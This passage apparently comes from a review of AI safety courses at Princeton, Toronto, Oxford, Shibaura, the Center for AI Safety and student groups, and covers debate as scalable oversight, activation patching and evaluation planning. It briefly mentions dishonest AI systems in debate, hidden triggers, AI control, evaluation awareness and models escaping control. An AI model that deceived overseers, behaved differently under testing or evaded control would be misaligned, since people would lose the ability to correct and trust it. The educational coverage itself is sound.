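If the average falls from 6.5 to 5.2, the critics have changed some minds, but this doesn't show they were right, because the class may have followed the better speakers. Researchers who hope people can supervise advanced AI by judging debates face the same problem.

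The assigned role of critic makes it easier for a reluctant student to attack a famous researcher's work, because nobody can take assigned criticism as disloyal or rude. The Harvard course had too little criticism, at least for the students who wanted to challenge its guests. Princeton also had guests from industry, including Barak, who spoke in March 2025 about *deliberative alignment*, an OpenAI method that teaches a model a written specification and trains it to reason about the rules before it answers. Students had to submit a question for him beforehand.

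Each Princeton student took part in two debates, which counted for 35% of the grade. Participation, including at least four written responses to readings, counted for 15%. The other 50% was for a project done in groups of two or three, which began with a short grant proposal explaining why the work was worth doing. The proposal was due on 7 March and the paper on 6 May. This gave students two months to finish after the proposal, compared with about one month for the whole project at Harvard.

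Henderson also drew more on engineering than Barak did. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who works on safety filters for robots, was the guest speaker for the week on monitoring and control. The reading list included papers on both control barrier functions and language models. One paper used ideas from control theory to keep a long conversation from drifting towards harmful answers. The class is one of the few that cover both the robotics side of AI safety and frontier models.

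The debate format covers research unevenly. Henderson listed 32 readings for the week on interpretability, but the class debated only a few. Students chose the papers, so what they learned depended on their classmates' taste. A reader of Barak's *Call for suggestions* called the debates quite good for fostering deeper engagement, but that is one person's opinion. The before-and-after scores would be more informative, especially if somebody checked whether the papers that lost support later turned out to be wrong.

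### Toronto's open problems

This autumn, Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is teaching *Mathematics for AI Safety* (MAT1510), a course that starts from unanswered questions. It meets online and at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, for three hours of lectures a week from 14 September to 9 December. The course has room for 60 students.

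The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) has ten weeks of topics, followed by two weeks of project presentations. It starts with the growth of AI capabilities and the theory of why neural networks learn, then covers training, attacks, the geometry of a model's internal numbers, and how AI agents cooperate or compete. Later weeks cover safety guarantees, including formal verification, and the mathematics of goal-directed behaviour.

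The eighth week is about scalable oversight, which was also the last topic in Stanford's CS120. People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves, as in mathematics.

Suppose a powerful but untrustworthy computer claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. It gives the answer C. Repeating the work in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead make a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, and test whether

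A(Br) = Cr.

This takes at most three million multiplications, because the checker never multiplies one whole table by another. The two sides are always equal if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

To see why, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If C is wrong, at least one column of D contains a nonzero number. Switching the entry for that column in any list r from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, changes Dr, so Dr can't be zero for both versions of the list. All possible lists fall into such pairs, so at most half of them fail to reveal the error. After 20 random lists, the probability of accepting a wrong answer is less than one in a million, and the checker has done about 6% of the original work.

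Debate can extend this kind of checking. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the sum of a million numbers, and a judge can look up only one of the numbers. The judge asks each system for the totals of the first half and the second half. If each system's two totals add up to the sum it claimed, the systems must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and repeats the question. After 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge looks it up and the honest system wins, even though the judge couldn't have added up all the numbers.

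Researchers do not yet know which problems such methods can handle. The claim that a large program contains no dangerous flaw cannot be broken down into exact steps the way a sum can. A dishonest system could also give an argument with a million plausible steps and one mistake. The honest system may correctly identify the conclusion as false but be unable to find the mistake. Mathematicians can try to work out which kinds of question still give the honest side an advantage, so that developers know when they can rely on debate.

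These questions are close to Barak's research background. In discussing his plans, he notes the connection to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, but says he intends to keep his course very empirical. Liokumovich has chosen the opposite approach, so his students will learn more about what holds for every possible model and probably less about how any particular model behaves.

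The grade depends on the final project, in which students should aim for a new contribution to the field. The Fields Institute argues that this is realistic because many basic questions remain open. But a question can also be open because it is very hard. A participant in the same discussion compared the central problem of alignment to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers on P versus NP often work on smaller, related problems because they can prove that whole classes of direct approaches fail. Toronto students who want a result by December would also do well to choose smaller, related problems.

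The course has no formal prerequisites, although few students without a strong background in mathematics could contribute something new in twelve weeks. It is still under way, so it has no results to judge.

### A week at Oxford

The University of Oxford has fitted a similar range of topics into a five-day course, which Fazl Barez taught from 13 to 17 October 2025. Lectures ran for three hours each morning from Monday to Thursday and were open to any Oxford student. The three-hour afternoon labs were only for students of AIMS, a doctoral training programme in autonomous systems. Friday was for guest speakers, including Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda.

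According to Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), the lab sessions closely followed the lectures. On Monday, students studied simple simulated agents that satisfied their instructions in unintended ways. On Tuesday they worked on training from human feedback, and on Thursday they practised making policy.

Wednesday's lab was on *activation patching*, a method for finding which of a model's internal numbers affect its answer. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The student runs the first sentence again, but replaces some of the internal numbers with those from the second. If the answer changes to "Rome", those numbers carried information about the place. If it doesn't, the student tries a different part of the model.

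AIMS students got 12 hours of supervised practice in one week, the kind of work that some Harvard students had missed. They had much less time to pursue a question of their own. To pass, they had to take part in the labs and write a 1,500-word report, due the following Monday, on one way alignment can fail.

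## A short course without programming at Shibaura Institute of Technology

Unlike the Oxford course, a seven-week graduate course at Shibaura Institute of Technology, a private university in Japan, had no labs or programming. Students practised planning tests of AI systems, mostly through group discussion. Tan and colleagues, who presented the course at the conference AAAI-26, concluded from a survey of the 2024 class that this design is "both feasible and effective". Running the course with 35 students shows that it is feasible, but their measurements provide much less evidence about whether it is effective.

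### The comparison behind the course

Tan and colleagues first reviewed nine published courses, three from Japan and six from elsewhere. They asked whether each helps students recognise how AI systems fail, plan and run tests, and argue for ways to reduce the risk. The university courses outside Japan, including Stanford's CS120 and a student-led course at Berkeley, taught how models work and the main concepts of AI safety, and gave students practice in evaluation. Carnegie Mellon's *Trustworthy AI*, for example, covers jailbreaks, tampered training data and models that memorise private information, and includes assignments or projects. The Japanese courses focused more on ethics and general AI literacy, with less structured practice in testing.

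National policy also favours literacy. Japan's education ministry accredits university programmes as part of its aim to teach every student, about 500,000 a year, basic mathematics, data science and AI (MEXT, 2025). A higher level, on applying AI in a student's own field, is meant for about half as many.

The comparison is too small and selective to establish a difference between countries. Four of the six foreign entries have "AI safety" or "trustworthy AI" in their titles. The Japanese entries are a course on social justice, a curriculum in human-centred AI, and a set of non-credit workshops on ethics and governance. Safety courses will generally include more safety testing than ethics courses. The one foreign entry on ethics, from MIT, got the same "Limited" rating for technical practice as the Japanese ethics courses, which suggests the rating depends more on a course's subject than on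 its country.

The Japanese entries were also odd choices for this purpose. The University of Tokyo's *AI and Social Justice* (2024) was a two-week summer course described on its page as "not a computer science course". The University of Tsukuba's curriculum is more technical than its label suggests, since *Human-centered AI A* teaches robotics and a statistical method called sparse modelling, with exercises on real data.

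At least one relevant course is missing. Five of the fourteen classes in Institute of Science Tokyo's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered language models, including their alignment, security and interpretability, and all fourteen combined a lecture with an exercise. Such courses may still be rare in Japan. The 2026 syllabus for this one has only seven classes and no longer covers alignment or the interpretability of language models.

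### Seven Wednesday mornings

Each session lasted three and a half hours and replaced two weeks of an ordinary semester. It opened with five minutes on the day's goals, followed by 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks. After a break, seven fixed groups of five or six students discussed an assigned topic for an hour and prepared a short slide. They then had 30 minutes for presentations and questions, about four minutes per group, before a five-minute wrap-up.

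| Week | Main topics | Student work and guest talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basics of machine learning | Reading notes |
| 2 | Neural networks and early generative models | Discussion of why a model can fit its training data but fail on new examples |
| 3 | Overview of alignment | Guest talk on building a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models |
| 4 | Agent foundations and corrigibility | Midterm presentations and a guest talk |
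| 5 | Outer and inner alignment | Discussion of methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers using written principles |
| 6 | Evaluation tools, interpretability and governance | Guest talk on alignment and agent safety |
| 7 | Review | Final presentations and reports |

*Corrigibility* means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. *Outer alignment* means giving a system the right objective, which the designer of the dust-collecting robot failed to do. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective even in new situations. It can fail when a model learns to pursue something that only coincided with the objective during training, as grass coincided with cows in the photographs.

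Tan and colleagues set five learning objectives. Students should be able to explain the basics of machine learning and generative models, describe how training and deployment lead to failures, distinguish the main safety concepts, plan an evaluation and suitable remedies, and present their evidence. The course requires students to plan evaluations, whereas the comparison covered whether courses teach students to plan *and run* them. Because the comparison's standard included required practice in activities such as red-teaming, Shibaura's own course might also have been rated "Limited".

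According to the paper, attendance counts for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30%, and the final presentation and report for 50%. Students need more than 60% to pass. The presentations and report are group work, so a student who attends every session passes if the group earns more than half of the marks for them.

The official syllabus for the same year, Shibaura's *Artificial Intelligence: Applications & Safety* (2024), divides the grade differently, with half for presentation and communication and half for discussion. It doesn't mention attendance marks or a written report. The instructors may have changed their plans after the university last updated that page in September 2024, but both schemes grade students mainly on working and speaking in groups.

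### What a group produces

For the midterm, each group chooses one failure and sketches the risk, some possible tests and one or two remedies. The final report is more than two pages long and adds the people affected and a criterion for success. No two groups may choose the same topic.

Suppose a group chooses *hallucination*, in which a model states something false as if it were true, and applies it to a university chatbot that answers exchange students' questions about visas. The group has to describe the risk precisely enough to test, such as "the chatbot may state a rule or deadline that contradicts the official guidance or isn't in it" rather than "the chatbot may be wrong."

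The group then considers who could be harmed. A student who misses the real deadline might lose the right to stay in the country. Students who can't read the official guidance in Japanese are most at risk, because they can't easily check the chatbot's answer. Staff in the international office would have to deal with the consequences.

The group could test the chatbot by writing 300 questions, including some that the guidance doesn't answer and the chatbot should refer to the office. Two students would separately compare every answer with the guidance. The group should set its success criterion before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

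To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers contain a false rule, the group needs the chatbot to answer all 300 questions without stating one. A chatbot that states a false rule in 1% of its answers would pass this test only about 5% of the time. If three of the 300 answers contained a false rule, the measured rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%. These figures assume that the 300 questions resemble the ones exchange students ask.

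As a remedy, the university could make the chatbot quote the sentence in the guidance that supports each rule it states, and block any answer whose quotation doesn't appear in the guidance. This would catch invented quotations but not real ones about the wrong kind of visa. It might also block so many good answers that students go back to a general chatbot. The group should therefore propose repeating the test with this check in place and counting the blocked answers too.

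Students can write this plan without programming, and six of them could carry out the first test by hand, with 50 questions each. But Tan and colleagues required only a plan, and they don't report whether any group carried one out. Students who stop at the plan may never find out that their two markers disagree about what counts as a false rule, or that the chatbot answers differently when asked the same question twice.

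### What students reported

The university's anonymous survey had five rating questions, and 19 of the 35 students gave valid responses. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of students.

| Question | Highest rating | Second highest | Neutral | Second lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved the machine-learning aims | 13 (68%) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Achieved the aims on applications | 10 (53%) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
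| Achieved the ethics and safety aims | 11 (58%) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Own engagement in class | 11 (58%) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Satisfaction | 9 (47%) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 19 (84%) were satisfied. On each of the three learning questions, two students (about 10%) answered "not at all achieved" and nobody chose the next rating up. If the same two students gave all these answers, they may have learned nothing, or they may have read the scale backwards. Only one student rated satisfaction below neutral, so at least one student who gave the lowest rating for learning wasn't dissatisfied.

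Tan and colleagues offer other explanations for the low ratings. Some students knew little machine learning when the course began, anyone who missed a morning missed the equivalent of two weeks, and a few had expected to write code.

None of the questions was about planning an evaluation, the skill at the centre of the course. The three learning questions match the three goals in the official syllabus, which doesn't include evaluation plans. The paper still reports that students gained confidence in planning evaluations and remedies. The comments it quotes don't support this either, since they are about a basic understanding of machine learning and an awareness of risks and alignment.

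Ten students answered each of the two open questions. Several planned to continue learning, but with code. The students' suggestions included "more technical with actual coding", fewer or deeper guest talks, more detailed current cases, and more structured discussion with classmates. In response, Tan and colleagues proposed short preparatory videos with a quiz, five- to eight-minute demonstrations by the instructor, and a case that groups would work through from start to finish.

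Some of the later changes fit these suggestions. Shibaura's 2025 syllabus lists basic machine learning as the prerequisite, rather than linear algebra and calculus, and names two guest speakers instead of three. One of them was to discuss evaluations for particular applications, which is close to what the groups have to plan. The syllabus doesn't mention the videos, the quiz or the demonstrations.

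The first six of the course's fourteen half-sessions cover machine learning and generative models, and about three cover alignment. In 2024, three of the seven full sessions were about alignment, so the course seems to have cut that part by about half, although it added two half-sessions on governance. The 2026 syllabus keeps this balance and includes students from Phenikaa University in Vietnam, who join the first two classes remotely.

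### Is discussion enough?

Tan and colleagues acknowledge most of the survey's weaknesses. It was voluntary, which may have favoured satisfied students, and it relied on self-ratings. The instructors gave no test before or after the course, didn't have the final reports marked blind, and had no comparison group.

The paper still concludes that the design worked, partly because students rated their safety reasoning about as highly as their knowledge of machine learning. But students who enjoyed the course may have rated everything highly. Students who heard the same lectures without group discussion might also have given the same answers.

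Courses with very different methods also get high ratings. *Bridging the Skills Gap* (2025) describes a course where students built software with AI tools, and 27 of 28 said they had become more confident about using them in real projects. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) reports that 25 of 26 students agreed they had learned ethical AI practice. When ratings are this high, it is hard to tell from them whether programming helps.

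Asking students to rate themselves at the start as well would be only a small improvement. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) reports that students' average rating of their own technical knowledge rose from 3.72 to 6.76. At the end, students rated their starting knowledge even lower than they had at the time. People new to a subject often can't tell how much they don't know. Students with stronger computing skills may also have been more likely to finish, which would raise the second average even if nobody had learned anything.

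One of Shibaura's seven groups later turned its project into a peer-reviewed paper for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The paper is better evidence of skill than a rating because people outside the course judged it. It shows what one group could do with extra effort, but it shows little about the other six.

A randomised comparison could show whether students need practical work. Half the groups would spend the discussion hour discussing a case, as they do now, and the others would spend it running a prepared test on a chatbot through a web page. Before and after the course, working alone, each student would write a plan for testing an unfamiliar chatbot in which staff had planted ten faults. Markers who didn't know how the student had been taught would carry out the plan and count the faults they found. Students on a waiting list could do the same task at the same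 times, to show how much people improve without the course.

With 35 students, such a study could reliably detect only a very large difference between the two kinds of group, nearly one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from student to student). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need 128 students, or about 66 if they adjusted for scores on the first test and these correlated with scores on the second at 0.7. But students who work in the same group tend to get similar scores, so each extra member adds less information. If group membership accounted for a tenth of the remaining variation, researchers would need about 92 students instead of 66, which would take Shibaura three years at 35 students a year.

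## Open textbooks and student-run courses

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, reaches far more students than Shibaura's 35 a year. It had taught over 500 people through its online course by June 2025, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wrote the course textbook. He had earlier produced *Intro to ML Safety* (2022), a more technical course for people who knew machine learning (ML).

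### Intro to ML Safety

According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, the Center thought no existing course introduced students to safety research based on machine learning experiments or had the usual lectures, readings and assignments of a university course. It also thought most existing material assumed that readers were unusually open to arguments about existential risk, and it wanted to reach researchers who weren't. Hendrycks had spent eight months on the course.

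| Part | Main topics | Programming assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Breaking down risks, models of accidents, rare extreme events | None |
| Robustness | Attacks and unusual conditions | Making a model harder to attack |
| Monitoring | Unusual inputs, a model's confidence, hidden triggers | Detecting unusual inputs and hidden triggers |
| Alignment | Honesty, avoiding the pursuit of power, machine ethics | Finding inconsistencies in models trained on ethics |
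| Systemic safety | AI for forecasting and computer security, cooperation | None |

The Intro to ML Safety course opens with a review of neural networks and ends with lectures on existential risk. *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety* describes an eight-week online version for people who want research careers. One edition of this version required only two programming assignments, and students could choose a general exercise on neural networks as one of them.

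One lecture on monitoring covers *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If only 60% are right, a hospital that relies on those answers will see twice as many mistakes as it expects.

### What the course takes from safety engineering

*Hazard analysis* is the practice of looking for sources of danger before they cause harm. Students begin with *risk decomposition*, which splits a risk into parts that people can reduce separately. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write

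Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

Hazard is how common and severe the source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which students read in the first week, uses the example of a wet floor. Suppose a shop's floor is wet for two hours a day, 60 customers an hour walk across it, and one in 1,000 of them falls and gets hurt. The shop can expect 2 × 60 × 0.001 = 0.12 injuries a day, or about one every eight days. A fan that dries the floor in half the time reduces the hazard to one hour. A warning sign that sends two thirds of customers another way reduces exposure to 20 an hour. A handrail that halves the chance of injury reduces vulnerability to 0.0005. With all three, the expected number falls to 1 × 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 injuries a day, or one every 100 days.

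The course links each part of the equation to a field of AI research. Alignment makes the model less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety, which includes computer security and how organisations make decisions, can reduce all three.

The calculation for the shop assumes that the three measures don't affect each other. If customers ignore the sign because they trust the handrail, the shop will have more injuries than calculated. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. This avoids the problem, but it also means their equation can't be used to calculate how much risk a measure removes.

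They also suggest dividing the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. If nobody could recover from losing control of a powerful AI system, that ability would be zero and the risk would be infinite. But the same is true of every existential risk, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion, so the equation can't help anyone decide which to work on first.

Students then learn several models of accidents. *Summary of ML Safety Course* explains that in *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers rank failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. Engineers often score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A disaster with scores of 10, 1 and 10 gets 100, while a nuisance with scores of 4, 6 and 5 gets 120, so a team that follows the ranking will fix the nuisance first.

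The *bow tie* model puts the accident in the middle, with measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. In the *Swiss cheese* model, the layers of defence are slices of cheese, and an accident happens when their holes line up. Both models describe accidents as a chain from cause to effect, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that many accidents involve feedback loops. For example, a developer in a hurry may cut testing, find fewer faults, and take this as evidence that it can cut testing further. The course therefore includes STAMP, a model in which engineers look for failures of control throughout an organisation and its regulators.

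The lecture on rare extreme events covers quantities whose past values are a poor guide to future ones. If the chance that a disaster costs more than x million dollars is 1/x, doubling the cost only halves the chance. On a bell curve, an event six standard deviations above the average is about 1.4 million times rarer than one three standard deviations above it. An insurer who has seen only small losses and assumes a bell curve will badly underestimate the chance of a large one.

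Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If a catastrophe that ends civilisation has a 1% chance of happening each year, it will happen after about 100 years on average. Another nine extends this to about 1,000 years. For most systems, some level of reliability is good enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this isn't true of systems that could cause a permanent catastrophe.

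### A textbook for everyone else

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) covers many of the same ideas for readers who have never studied AI or philosophy. The book is 603 pages long and free online. Readers can skip its few formulas without losing the main points.

The Center for AI Safety's book *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* has three sections, according to its announcement. The first introduces modern AI and four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, arms races, careless organisations and AI systems that escape control. The second covers the safety of individual systems, safety engineering and complex systems. The third is about what goals AI systems should have, why competitors find it hard to cooperate, and how governments and companies could manage the risks.

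Readers can test themselves with review questions. In *Risk Decomposition*, they have to suggest ways to reduce the risk of a crash on icy roads. The model answer is to put grit on the road (hazard), drive less (exposure) and wear a seatbelt (vulnerability).

In 2024 the Center's online course had nine weeks of small-group discussions, followed by four weeks for a personal project. The Center expected participants to spend about five hours a week on it. Finishing the whole book in nine weeks would have meant reading 67 pages a week, so many participants probably followed Hendrycks's suggestion to choose chapters. An abridged and updated version on Coursera has only three modules.

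It is hard to tell how many universities teach from either text. In a comment on the 2022 announcement, an organiser wrote that some universities would run Intro to ML Safety that autumn, without naming them. Smith offers lecture slides to teachers and mentions that Boaz Barak, who teaches the Harvard course, has endorsed the textbook, but this doesn't show that his students read it. The 500 students in Smith's figure took the Center's own course.

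### An engineer's objections

About a month after the release of Intro to ML Safety, an oil and gas engineer who had never worked in machine learning published *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer liked the course's practical approach but had many objections. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create the course, added replies to the text.

The reviewer found the course's threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe) too vague. The lectures on existential risk gave brief arguments and the opinions of famous people. They didn't explain how a deceptive model, for example, could lead to human extinction, or how the methods in the rest of the course would prevent it. Woodside replied that this part was unfinished and should be complete by the end of autumn.

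In the comments on *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a reader defended the course's short treatment of existential risk, arguing that some students only want the technical content and that a long section might make them think they have to accept the arguments about existential risk before they can work on the methods. The reviewer answered that it would be better to drop the topic than to quote famous people without properly discussing the arguments. The reviewer was right, because students can't judge whether a method reduces a danger that nobody has described. The Center later added readings on catastrophic risks, and the textbook starts with scenarios.

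The review also called the course's main categories fuzzy. In one of its examples, researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. A student could call this a failure of robustness, because the mouse failed in new conditions, or a failure of alignment, because it had learned the wrong goal.

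Another objection was that the course put monitoring on the right side of the bow tie, among the measures that limit damage. An alarm that detects a wet floor can prevent a fall, but it doesn't make the fall hurt less. Woodside replied that monitoring can also stop people from using an AI system in dangerous conditions, but that is prevention too, so it supports the reviewer. Where monitoring belongs depends on which event is in the middle. A monitor that stops an agent after it deletes its first file limits the damage if the middle event is that first deletion, but counts as prevention if the event is the loss of the whole archive.

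The reviewer doubted that methods for image classifiers would work on much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed, but thought the methods could still show what general robustness requires. He rejected the suggestion that robustness research mainly makes models more capable, because models that resist attacks tend to be less accurate.

The reviewer also preferred a simpler equation, in which risk is the probability of an event times its severity. The textbook now starts with that equation, then introduces the three-part version.

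### Results from the first students

The Center tried out Intro to ML Safety in the summer of 2022 on the ML Safety Scholars, who were mostly undergraduates and received a stipend. The online programme spent two weeks on machine learning, three on neural networks and three on safety, and ended with an optional project. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. The most common reasons for leaving were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend time on other things (12), and eight students had plagiarised.

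All 63 graduates answered an anonymous survey, because they had to complete it to receive their final payment. Of these, 44 (70%) said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made the problem seem less important. Students who left the programme didn't take the survey. If none of them changed their minds, the 44 would be 42% of those who started.

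Two thirds of the graduates had already read a book on AI safety, and 90% had had some contact with the field or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long supported AI safety work. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the unconvinced researchers the Center hoped to reach.

Woodside writes that students mostly did well on a final exam and that the results suggested some grasp of the safety material, but the students took no comparable exam at the start. The work on neural networks was so difficult that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of three.

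Graduates who had taken an online course in machine learning or advanced mathematics did not get significantly different grades from those who hadn't. Preparation may still matter, because some of the students who found the work too difficult had left before graduating. Most graduates (78%) spent more than 20 hours a week on the programme, and 47% spent more than 30.

Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times men's (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12). The more usual 95% interval would be about 1.7 to 18, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Woodside regretted not doing more to contact students who were falling behind, especially women.

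Many graduates said they were trying to work in AI safety. Woodside planned to survey them again the following spring to see what they were doing, which he called the real test of the programme. Even that survey would need a comparison group, since many students were already interested in such careers when they applied.

The weekly discussions went badly. The programme had too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, so students met in online rooms without a leader, and some found that nobody else had turned on a camera. Woodside decided that future discussions would need a facilitator.

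### Student groups and BlueDot Impact

Students at many universities run reading groups that rely on facilitators. Many of these groups took their format from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course whose curriculum the researcher Richard Ngo wrote. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact developed it into a series of online courses. Participants join a cohort, read at home and meet regularly in small groups to discuss the material with a facilitator.

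At MIT, MAIA uses experienced teaching assistants to lead its small groups, but it has dropped the homework. Its AI Safety Fundamentals programme ran in spring 2026 and again, online, in the summer. The summer curriculum starts with a self-paced introduction to machine learning, which is presumably optional. The eight weekly topics are:

1. trends in AI and forecasts of its progress
2. outer alignment
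3. inner alignment
4. threat models
5. control and scalable oversight
6. interpretability and testing
7. governance and legal liability
8. research and careers.

In this order, students learn how a model could acquire the wrong goals before they consider what harm it could do. The engineer's complaint about vague threat models would be less justified here, because a whole week covers dangers such as biological terrorism, cyberwarfare and *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence as society relies more on AI. The next week starts with *AI control*, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it tries to cause harm.

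The organisers can update the programme quickly. In spring, MAIA's list for the sixth week included tests of what models can do and tend to do. In summer, the week instead included *evaluation awareness* (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) and ways to detect deception.

Without homework, busy students can take part more easily, but they can't go into much depth. If each meeting lasted two hours, the programme would take 16 hours in total, less than most ML Safety Scholars spent in one week.

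Berkeley lets students teach their classmates in for-credit courses under a faculty sponsor. The student-led AI safety course in the Shibaura team's comparison is one of them. Credit gives students a reason to finish the work, while MIT's programme depends on its students' interest.

A reading group can also award credit without becoming a lecture course. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a graduate reading group run by a statistician, a philosopher and a doctoral student. Members read one or two papers a week and hear a 45-minute presentation. A limited number can earn two units for regular attendance, participation and a group project.

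Student groups also borrow from each other. Berkeley's BASIS adapted the curriculum for its AI policy fellowship from one by Harvard's student group. This saves new organisers a lot of work, but a gap in one reading list can easily spread to the next.

Individual accounts are weak evidence of how well these courses work, because people who give up halfway are much less likely to write one. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, for example, a software engineer writes that the course filled many gaps in his knowledge and that the interpretability unit changed what he was working on.

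### Who writes the first curriculum

Advocacy groups and organisations that depend on grants wrote much of the early teaching material on AI safety. One advantage was speed, since a small nonprofit doesn't need a faculty committee to approve a syllabus. Intro to ML Safety came out three years before Harvard's first course on the subject.

Another advantage was coherence. Hendrycks and his colleagues divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety in their research papers, their course and part of the textbook, so students need to learn these terms only once. But the categories that confused the engineer also appear in all three, and a department with several teachers would have been more likely to question them.

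The organisers' aims affect what they count as success. In its announcement, the Center talks of bringing more machine-learning researchers into the field, and MIT's programme ends with a week on careers. Among the things that went well, Woodside lists the 44 students who came to see AI safety as more important. A university teacher would normally want students to be able to assess the arguments, whichever conclusion they reached. Woodside himself wrote that he should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and the final assignment in Intro to ML Safety encourages students to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

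The choice of topics was narrow in other ways. The Center left out research without machine learning experiments, which would exclude much of the theory of agents that Shibaura's students discuss in their fourth week. The textbook has "ethics" in its title, but bias, the most common topic in American AI ethics courses, is only one of several topics in its chapter on individual systems and is not among its four main sources of catastrophe.

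Research in the two fields also describes risks differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists misinformation and leaks of private information under ethics, and AI-assisted coups and the design of biochemical weapons under safety. A student who reads only one field's introduction could easily mistake its list of risks for the whole subject.

University teachers can use this material without adopting its point of view. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* describes a course that combined AI safety with philosophy and the social study of technology, to avoid simply copying the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. The instructor still planned to recommend that curriculum near the end of the semester, after students had seen the subject from other angles. Teachers could also assign a chapter by Hendrycks with a reply from someone who disagrees,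 as Stanford's governance course pairs *AI 2027* with *AI as Normal Technology*.

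## What a coherent curriculum would need

Teachers have plenty of material on AI safety, but few students will take several courses on it unless their degrees leave room. American universities are creating AI degrees quickly. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 institutions that together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. In April 2026 they found 73 undergraduate majors in AI, 89 minors and 118 concentrations, which are specialised tracks within another degree. They report a total of 361 programmes, although the categories on their map add up to 370.

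The count at the end of January was only 62 majors. Users can send in corrections, so some of the 11 added since then may be older programmes that the search missed.

### What AI degrees require

Of the 66 majors with complete published requirements, 92% require a general AI course and 77% require machine learning. Only 25 of these majors (38%) and 21 of the 87 minors (24%) require a course on responsible or ethical AI. Muzny and colleagues have no separate category for safety, so their figures don't show how many students have to study it. They might have counted a course on robot collisions under robotics and one on red-teaming under miscellaneous AI.

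The average major has room for a few safety courses. It includes 18 credits of specified AI courses and 10 of AI electives, and a typical American course is worth three credits. But the total for specified courses ranges from 3 to 42 credits across majors, and some majors have no AI electives.

A university can take one or two years to approve a new degree, while a department can add a concentration to a degree it already has. Teachers also disagree about whether an AI major is a good idea. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) describes discussions in which one expert asked what graduates would do in ten years if their AI degree had focused on language models. A dean's more practical reason for creating AI programmes was that a hundred fewer students had enrolled in computer science. The worry about narrow degrees applies even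 more to a major in AI safety, so the subject probably fits better as a concentration.

### The CS2023 guidelines

About once a decade, professional societies publish guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest, CS2023, comes from the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It divides the subject into 17 areas and recommends 270 classroom hours that every student should have.

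Eaton and Epstein, who helped write the guidelines, report in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that AI gets 16 of those hours. Muzny and colleagues give 12, probably because they leave out four hours that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. The 2013 guidelines required no hours on AI.

Five of the 16 hours are for search, four for machine learning and three for applications and their effects on society. In the last three, teachers should work through a real application, explain the basics of generative models, and cover ethics, fairness, trust, explainability, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. Even if they spent all three hours on those seven issues, each would get about 26 minutes. None of the guidelines' 12 units on AI has "safety" in its title.

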